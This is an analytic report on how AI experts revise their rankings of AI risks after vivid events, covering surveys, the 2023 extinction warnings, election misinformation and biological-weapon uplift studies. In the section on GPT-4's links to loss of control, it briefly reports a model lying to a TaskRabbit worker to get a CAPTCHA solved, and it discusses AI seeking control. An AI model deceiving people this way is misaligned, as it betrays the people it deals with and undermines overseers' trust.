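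*The guarded engagement loop* notes, in its discussion of public attitudes to AI, that negative headlines attract more readers, which puts null results at a disadvantage before any expert sees them. However, experts can be right to react less to a null result. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model has it and never if it doesn't. A positive result should raise the estimate to 100%, but a negative one should lower it only to about 12%. Researchers should therefore compare each reaction with the change that the test's accuracy justifies. An expert who stays at 25% after the negative result is ignoring evidence.

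Most of the data for these tests don't exist yet:

| Test | Data needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | The same experts' probabilities at regular intervals, including quiet months | The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which doesn't rank risks by priority |
| Spread | Ratings of related and unrelated risks before and after a demonstration | A "before" measurement of 24 risks by Saeri and colleagues, from late 2025 |
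| Strength | Reactions to demonstrations that researchers had graded by strength, ideally shown to experts at random | Apparently nothing for AI experts |
| Null results | Forecasts before and after both alarming and reassuring results, and the accuracy of each test | "Before" forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which ended too early to record reactions |

The test for strength would be the easiest to run because it doesn't require waiting for an event. Researchers could give half of a group of experts a report of an AI system breaking into a defended network, and the other half an equally dramatic report in which the network had no defenders. If both groups raised their estimates by the same amount, the experts would be responding to how dramatic the report was.

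### The case for paying attention to vivid events

Experts can't study every risk closely, so they need some way to decide where to look. Kuran and Sunstein accept that relying on what comes to mind may be entirely rational for people with limited time and information. They also think campaigns to publicise a risk often do good by starting debates about long-neglected problems.

A vivid event can also correct an estimate that was too low. According to Gallagher, most researchers who study flood insurance believe Americans buy too little of it, so homeowners' coverage may be closer to the right level just after a flood than ten years later. An incident could similarly correct experts' estimates of an AI risk they had hardly considered before.

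In the best case, the event prompts experts to examine a threat model carefully. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, an expert might have looked into how companies monitor their agents and found good reasons to worry, even if the intrusion itself was weak evidence. Such an expert should be able to say which link in the threat model they reassessed and why, and their new estimate should persist after the story leaves the news.

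Salience can be a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't justify raising the risk's probability before anyone has investigated. Choosing what to investigate this way also misses risks that never produce a vivid event. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a compelling scenario can make it harder to think of different ones, so experts who examine a risk because of one incident may look mainly for repeats of it.

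### Colleagues and interests

Experts may also change their rankings because their colleagues have. This need not be irrational, but it can lead them to count the same evidence several times. Suppose an expert gives a danger a 10% chance and reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which justifies raising the estimate to about 14%. Four colleagues read the same report and become worried too. If the expert treats each colleague's reaction as separate evidence with the same ratio, the estimate rises to about 46%, although nobody has learned anything beyond the one report.

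In an informational cascade, experts who know little about the subject should move towards their peers' view, while those who know it well keep their own. Researchers could look for this pattern in the MIT study's data by checking who moved towards the group between rounds, though some participants may have moved because they found a good argument in the others' written reasons.

If experts are protecting their reputations, they should express more worry in public than in anonymous surveys, or less if alarm is unpopular among their colleagues. To measure the difference, researchers would need public and anonymous answers from the same people.

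Commercial or political interest could also explain a change in rankings. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to set off a cascade to advance their own agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. If interest is driving the change, it should follow funding rounds, elections or pending bills more closely than it follows demonstrations. Experts with the same information but different employers should also change their rankings in different directions. Critics offer this kind of explanation when they accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to their own advantage.

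A speaker with a stake in an issue can still be right, but their claim isn't evidence if they would have made it anyway. If a company would warn about its next model whether or not it had seen anything alarming, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Answering anonymously removes most of the incentive for participants to misstate their views for appearances, but not bias in the views they sincerely hold. Anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether participants with a stake in AI answered differently.

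### Whether one risk crowds out another

Some critics of extinction warnings believe they distract from harm that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* aims to rebut that editorial.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this idea on a total of 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. They were recruited online between February and June 2024. Some read five news items about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

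In the first experiment, the items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the third experiment found a similar increase. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, which looks more like worry about one risk increasing worry about another than reducing it, but the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

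One result pointed towards crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

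A blog post called *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. Hoes herself made a narrower claim in a University of Zurich announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments are good evidence about how worried people say they are shortly after reading a few headlines. But a person can rate every risk higher, while a funder with a fixed budget or a company with a small testing team has to choose between risks. The experiments also did not sample AI experts, who would start with more knowledge and firmer views.

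Research on doctors suggests that crowding out can happen when experts decide what to check next. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. It examined whether doctors were less likely to test for a clot in the lungs if the intake notes already mentioned heart failure. UCLA Health's summary of the results, which covered 108,000 patients, reported that fixing on such early information can delay testing for a clot. This differs a little from availability, because the doctors had the first explanation in front of them and didn't need to remember it. Still, a safety team that has just read about a cyberattack might neglect other dangers in a similar way.

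### A survey before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people's views changed over about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

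Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though 61% of them did not change their answer. The movement depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
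| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

No new AI capability appeared during the event, so the changes came from the arguments or the setting. Newcomers had more to learn from the arguments than experts did, but the same pattern would appear if a vivid talk mainly affected people who knew little else about the subject. A second survey a few months later would have helped distinguish these explanations, since an effect of vividness should fade sooner than a change based on an argument people understood and still accepted.

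Ten experts are too few to show that such talks don't affect experts. Even if experts were as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. The two who moved down are also too few to show a trend.

The audience was also not typical. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the matched group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, although the poll was anonymous. Because the survey asked about no other AI risk, it can't show whether extinction displaced other risks in people's rankings.

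## Misinformation and extinction warnings after ChatGPT and GPT-4

In the first half of 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, several famous AI researchers began warning that the technology might wipe out humanity. They had given interviews about the dangers of AI for years, so their earlier priorities are on record. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

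| | Main worries before 2023 | Near-term worry in 2023 | Longer-term worry in 2023 | Years until human-level AI: before → 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Autonomous weapons, manipulated elections | Fake text, pictures and video | AI taking control | 30–50 → 5–20 |
| Bengio | Killer robots, manipulation, job loss | Disruption of democracies | Loss of control | Decades to centuries → 5–20 |
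| Hofstadter | Human creativity proving easy to imitate | People trusting chatbots as authorities | Humans eclipsed, perhaps destroyed | Hundreds → perhaps 5, perhaps 20 |

Hinton and Bengio were already worried about manipulation before ChatGPT. Their views changed most on loss of control, which both had considered a remote risk.

### Hinton's reasons

At a conference in 2015, Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorize people, according to a New Yorker article quoted by New Savanna (2015). In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford's 2018 book of interviews, Hinton named nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student making a lethal virus as much bigger existential threats than AI.

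ChatGPT didn't immediately change Geoffrey Hinton's priorities. In a January 2023 interview, broadcast in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said ChatGPT's abilities were not significantly different from those of existing systems. When asked which implementations of AI concerned him, he named autonomous weapons. The question may have steered him towards misuse, and he declined to predict more than about five years ahead. But by May he had left Google so that he could warn people about machines taking control.

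He gave three reasons for the change. The first was that Google's PaLM model had explained a joke he made up. Hinton had told people for years that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke is funny, so this was good evidence for him because he had set the test beforehand. Google had already published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, so seeing it for himself seems to have mattered. His own test may reasonably have counted for more, since a company can pick its best examples and his joke was new.

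The second reason was a comparison with the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion, yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any person, according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. He inferred that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's.

The third was how digital systems share what they learn. Hinton (2023) explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their connection strengths. People have to teach each other slowly, through language. He already knew this in January, when he told On the Media that 10,000 copies could pool their knowledge as if they were telepathic. This ability matters more if the system being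 copied can reason, so the new models gave him grounds to take it more seriously.

All three reasons concern capability. No one had observed GPT-4 seeking power, and he relied on reasoning to connect intelligence to danger. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would do better with more control, so it would have a reason to seek it.

Hinton also described his shock at the new models, comparing them to aliens who had landed unnoticed because they spoke good English. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. These remarks show how strongly he felt, but they don't give others a reason to revise their estimates.

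### Bengio and Hofstadter

Bengio had rejected the takeover scenario more firmly. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), he said he was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. In Ford's book he called superintelligence scenarios "science fiction" and feared they were distracting from problems governments could deal with. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) reported that he was still warning about killer drones and surveillance.

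Bengio explained his change of mind in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, although he thought its basic design had probably not changed. If more computing power and data could produce that improvement, human-level AI might not require a scientific discovery.

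His other reasons concerned later links in the chain. Anyone could cheaply turn a harmless model to malicious ends by giving it new instructions or a little extra training, which widened access to dangerous abilities. AutoGPT, a program that set a language model to work on goals over the internet, showed that people would quickly build agents. Both reasons were based on observations of what users could do with the new models.

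But Bengio's most alarming conclusion, that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, came from reading about AI safety. Nobody had known how in 2019 either, when he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which makes the case for worrying about control. Bengio says he understood the argument then but did not absorb what it meant for his own work. ChatGPT seems to have sent him back to evidence that already existed. He could say which steps in his reasoning he had reconsidered and why, which suggests that he did not change his mind only because ChatGPT made the risk more vivid. He also acknowledged that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his judgement.

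Shock explains more of Hofstadter's change. In 2014 he told Google engineers that AI terrified him, mainly because human creativity might turn out to be easy to mechanize, but he was later a prominent critic of GPT-3. In *Doug Hofstadter*, the 2023 interview by Kim, he said that seeing his core beliefs collapse was traumatic and that he thought about it practically every day. He mainly feared that machines would make people insignificant. He also called the destruction of humanity "certainly conceivable", but didn't describe how it might happen.

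One of his surprises was technical, as he had not believed that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything deep. He also worried separately about false information. The Decoder (2023) quotes him as warning that if people mistakenly come to treat chatbots as reliable authorities, this could undermine "the very nature of truth". That risk depends on how much people trust the systems, and GPT-4's abilities are only indirect evidence of that trust.

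The three changes of mind were not independent. Bengio credits the argument about digital hardware to a talk by Hinton, and Hofstadter told Kim about an interview in which Hinton had said that part of him regretted his life's work. All three also gave a range of five to 20 years. They may have just chosen the same round numbers, but treating their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence probably counts some of it twice. Among AI researchers more broadly, the median estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

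### The two statements of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They named four dangers: propaganda and falsehoods flooding information channels, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. Bengio signed, explaining to WNYC Studios that such technology could disrupt democracies in the short term and lead to loss of control in the coming years. Hinton did not sign, and said in May that he didn't think stopping development was possible.

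The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on May 30. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't mention propaganda or jobs, or explain how AI would cause extinction.

Different organisations wrote the two texts, and the second was short enough for people with quite different threat models to sign, so its omission of misinformation doesn't show that experts had stopped worrying about it in the ten weeks between them. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed even though he did not believe AI would cause extinction. He was worried about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world and share the same vulnerabilities. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier,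 2023), he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Critics at the time suspected that AI's new visibility was driving the concern. Some made the distraction argument that Hoes and Gilardi later tested, Fortune (2023) reported. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called much of the extinction talk rhetoric. She said AI had been largely invisible until people could interact with it, which had a "visceral effect" on the public, according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). This explains the public's reaction well, but it works less well for Hinton and Bengio, who had worked with neural networks for decades. Still, both clearly reacted to using the models as well as to what they knew about them.

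### Why LeCun did not move

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the same models and called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

The first was about capability. In remarks quoted by Citi Newsroom, he said that a system could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to load a dishwasher, which a 10-year-old can learn in ten minutes. He concluded that something big was missing, because most human knowledge has nothing to do with language. According to Business Insider, he also said that the models could not plan or really reason, and that the debate was premature until someone had a design that could learn as well as a cat.

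His second argument, about propensity, was that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He argued that the drive to dominate comes from being a social species rather than from intelligence. Orangutans are intelligent but lack that drive, and politicians often employ people smarter than themselves who don't want their jobs.

LeCun already accepted that machines would surpass human intelligence, although he expected this to take years if not decades, according to Digital Trends. His not reacting to GPT-4 was consistent with this view, because he had little reason to raise his estimate of the long-run danger when he saw an early sign of progress he already expected.

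The claim that language models can't really reason has held up poorly, since OpenAI's models proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. But LeCun's argument that AI systems would lack a drive to dominate doesn't depend on that claim. Hinton replies that a system doesn't need such a drive to seek control if control is useful for whatever it is trying to do. GPT-4 couldn't settle that disagreement, and LeCun was still calling the threat "complete B.S." in October 2024, according to TechSpot.

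### The 2024 elections

Voters in more than 60 countries were due to go to the polls in 2024, which provided an early test of warnings about misinformation. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, Hinton expected fakes that ordinary people could not tell from reality and feared that people would eventually use the technology to sway elections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that interactive disinformation was among his greatest concerns with an election coming. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. These warnings rarely specified how many votes would change, so it is hard to judge how accurate they were.

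Some of the feared events happened. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Yet researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that such content changed the result of these elections or the US election, but warned that they had too little data to be sure about the US. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections, though that figure excludes any fakes they missed.

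In a December 2024 essay, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This suggests that the forecasts went wrong because, although GPT-4 and image generators made false content cheaper, liars already had enough of it and lacked people who would see and believe it.

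Later experiments gave more reason to worry about persuasion itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the most effective methods also tended to make them less accurate. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the US experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

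These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. If a real campaign got 2% of voters to have such a conversation and 5% of those switched sides, 0.1% of all votes would change and the margin would move by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election. The outcome depends heavily on how many voters have these conversations, which the experiments didn't measure. That number could grow as more people ask chatbots about politics, even if campaigns don't recruit them.

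### Whether misinformation fell in the rankings

Misinformation hardly fell in the rankings after 2024. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked it first again in the 2025 edition, though they answered before the US election, and second in the 2026 edition. It ranked fifth by severity in the MIT study of late 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion more because of its criteria than because of election results.

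Whether it should have fallen further depends on what experts had forecast. If AI fakes had overwhelmed voters' other sources of information, researchers would have noticed, so the lack of such findings in 2024 is strong evidence against that forecast. A small swing in one election is much harder to detect. If an expert had seen a 30% chance that AI content would swing a major election in 2024, and researchers would recognise such a swing only one time in five, finding nothing should lower the expert's estimate to about 26%.

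Experts could therefore reasonably remain worried about gradual damage to public trust. But this forecast differs from the one about 2024 and is harder to refute. Anyone who switched to it without changing misinformation's rank should say what result would now persuade them to rank it lower.

### Hinton and Bengio since 2023

Both men still warn mainly about loss of control, but Hinton's list of nearer dangers has changed. In his Nobel Prize speech of December 2024, quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, he began with divisive echo chambers, government surveillance and phishing, then moved on to engineered viruses and autonomous weapons, and then to machines more intelligent than people. He did not list the fake pictures and videos that had come first in May 2023. He didn't say why, and the speech was short, so the omission may not reflect a change of view.

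In a later interview published by The Singju Post, Hinton said that autonomous weapons had always been an obvious risk, but that he had been slow to see that AI might become smarter than people. *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (Shein, 2025) reports that by August 2025 he was proposing that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. The proposal addresses propensity, the link he had learned least about from GPT-4.

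In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems without goals of their own. That October, he and Hinton both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. The international report that Bengio chaired, published in February 2026, covers a much wider range of risks, but it represents many contributors, so it doesn't reliably indicate how he ranks those risks himself.

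The wider debate has moved in the same direction. In September 2026, ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* divided doomsday scenarios into those in which AI controls people and those in which hostile states or criminals use AI. It left out election fakes, although national security practitioners surveyed that summer still ranked automated disinformation second.

### The links GPT-4 gave evidence about

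When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published one direct test of the loss-of-control threat model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found them ineffective. During the tests, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA after claiming to have a vision impairment. The lie got much more attention than the reassuring overall result.

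| Link | Misinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong evidence: fluent text on any subject at very low cost | Moderate evidence: better reasoning, probably without a new design |
| Access or opportunity | Strong evidence: anyone could use the models | Some evidence: users soon built agents such as AutoGPT |
| Intent or propensity | Almost none: propagandists were already active | Very little: one lie during a test |
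| Failure of defences | Little: reach and trust depend on platforms and audiences | Little: researchers already lacked a reliable method of control |
| Damage | None | None |

GPT-4 was therefore a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Bengio had dismissed loss of control largely because human-level AI seemed so distant, so he had good reason to treat it as much more urgent. GPT-4 also justified a smaller increase in the estimated probability of extinction, mainly since there would be less time to learn how to control powerful AI. The case for ranking misinformation first was weaker because it rested on misinformation becoming cheaper to produce, which is not evidence that it influences voters more.

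## Biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Concern about AI and biological weapons began with tests that a company ran in private, and it grew without any public event comparable to the release of ChatGPT. Outside researchers spent the next three years trying to measure how much a language model helps someone develop such weapons.

### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that he was most concerned about risks two to three years away, when AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) distinguished these from bias, privacy problems and misinformation, which were already present, and from threats to humanity as a whole, which lay further off. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023),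 he said that the medium-term risks had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

Amodei was judging how urgent the risks were. He had signed the statement on extinction two months earlier and still called the long-term risks potentially real, but he thought they were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly.

Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity specialists. Some steps in causing biological harm require expertise that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the team examined whether AI could supply it. The models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

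Amodei described the findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but it kept outsiders from checking the findings. He also mentioned no comparison group, so a specialist with a search engine might have done nearly as well. His testimony was a good reason to run controlled experiments, but it gave little evidence of how large the risk was.

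### Planning with and without a language model

In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published an experiment titled *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for an attack. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. After seven weeks, eight specialists in biology and security scored the 12 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

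The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Only four teams worked without AI, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. One of the two models also refused many questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The result therefore reflects what the public could get from AI in 2023 more than what the models knew. A team's skills seemed to matter more than its access to AI. An extra team of people who were good at evading safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, though under a less strict scoring process. Judging by its chat logs, it did well mainly because it read scientific papers carefully.

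According to the key findings of RAND's report, planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of the time, and the experiment had not measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024) attributes a stronger conclusion to RAND's researchers, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state group, which the experiment's twelve plans can't establish. The report's more careful wording is consistent with *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a *Nature* article co-written by two RAND researchers, which urged governments to move faster to clarify which risks deserved most attention.

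Mouton and colleagues also report that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years used a biological weapon, and that these killed an average of 0.25 people each. This record is a strong reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, because it reflects everything an attack requires, including intent. It is less reassuring about the future if past attackers failed mainly because they lacked expertise, which AI might provide.

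OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

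The two teams interpreted their null results differently. RAND's researchers thought the models did not substantially increase the risk, while OpenAI thought GPT-4 might help experts find information and called for more research. Both interpretations fit the data, because neither experiment was large enough to distinguish a small benefit from none.

### The 2025 forecasts

In early 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to put numbers on the risk. The study, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises, included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI. The forecasters' answers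 were similar to those of the experts, whose medians were:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures the ability to identify what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to measure how teams of virologists scored, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best of five teams by April 2025.

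Perrigo (2025) reported in *Time*'s newsletter *In the Loop* that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. This claim combines the forecast of 1.5% with the news about o3. The inference is fair if the experts would have stood by their forecasts after learning the result, but they made them before they knew it. The evidence about how dangerous 2028 would be had changed, but the danger itself had not grown fivefold in a year.

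A fivefold rise is coherent only if the experts had given the capability at most a 20% chance, by the ceiling derived earlier. According to the chart captions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 0.3% estimate was unconditional, and the 1.5% estimate assumed that AI had reached the test result in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants expected this after 2030, so they may well have given it less than a 20% chance of happening so soon. For example, an expert who gave it a 5% chance would be consistent if they put the risk without it at about 0.24%.

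If the experts had thought the capability more likely, the medians still wouldn't prove that any of them was inconsistent. Take three imaginary experts:

| | Chance of the capability | Risk if AI has it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Expert C | 50% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Each expert's estimate of the overall risk is at least as large as the product of their other two estimates, as it should be. The median overall risk, however, is lower than the product of the other two medians, which is 0.75% (50% of 1.5%). This is possible because each median comes from a different expert.

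In the real forecasts, the median risk was slightly higher if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. This is puzzling because helping non-experts make a virus is much closer to an attack. Experts may have taken the test result as a sign that AI would be good at many other things too. They may also have been unable to distinguish finely between such small probabilities, in which case the fivefold increase is only a rough guide.

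The safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the risk that the new ability had added. They act on later links in the threat model. Safeguards on AI models limit access to dangerous help, and companies that screen DNA orders can refuse suspicious customers. However, the assumptions were demanding. Developers would have to keep the strongest models proprietary, because anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards.

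### The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards in 2025 before they had proof that their models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it added stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous biological requests and better security against theft of the model. The company had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model.

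In July OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its safety framework. OpenAI said it did so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for that rating.

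Neither decision required believing that the model was probably dangerous. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes how to convert test results into estimates of harm. In its main example, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of moderate complexity and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. A company that saw a one-in-ten chance of its model having this effect should expect 1,200 additional deaths a year. That would easily justify filters that inconvenience a few biologists, even though a one-in-ten chance is too low to justify telling the public that the model had crossed the threshold.

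These figures depend on a long series of guesses. They imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and a much lower toll would weaken the case. Still, they show why a precautionary decision is poor evidence of a company's best estimate. Outsiders could conclude from Anthropic's decision only that its tests no longer gave a comfortable margin of safety.

The warnings may have been more persuasive because almost everyone can picture a pandemic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time in May 2025 that somebody could try to make "something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. COVID-19 showed how much damage a pandemic can do, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a language model would help somebody start one.

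### Testing novices in a laboratory

By the time of these decisions, test scores had become hard to interpret. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions, whereas a novice has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand. A test score also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how far someone would have got with textbooks and videos. A model is therefore quite likely to score highly even if it gives novices little practical help. This makes a high score weaker evidence of such help than a measured difference between novices working in a laboratory with and without AI.

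Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

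Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Some results hinted at a benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, when each step was compared separately. Combining data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

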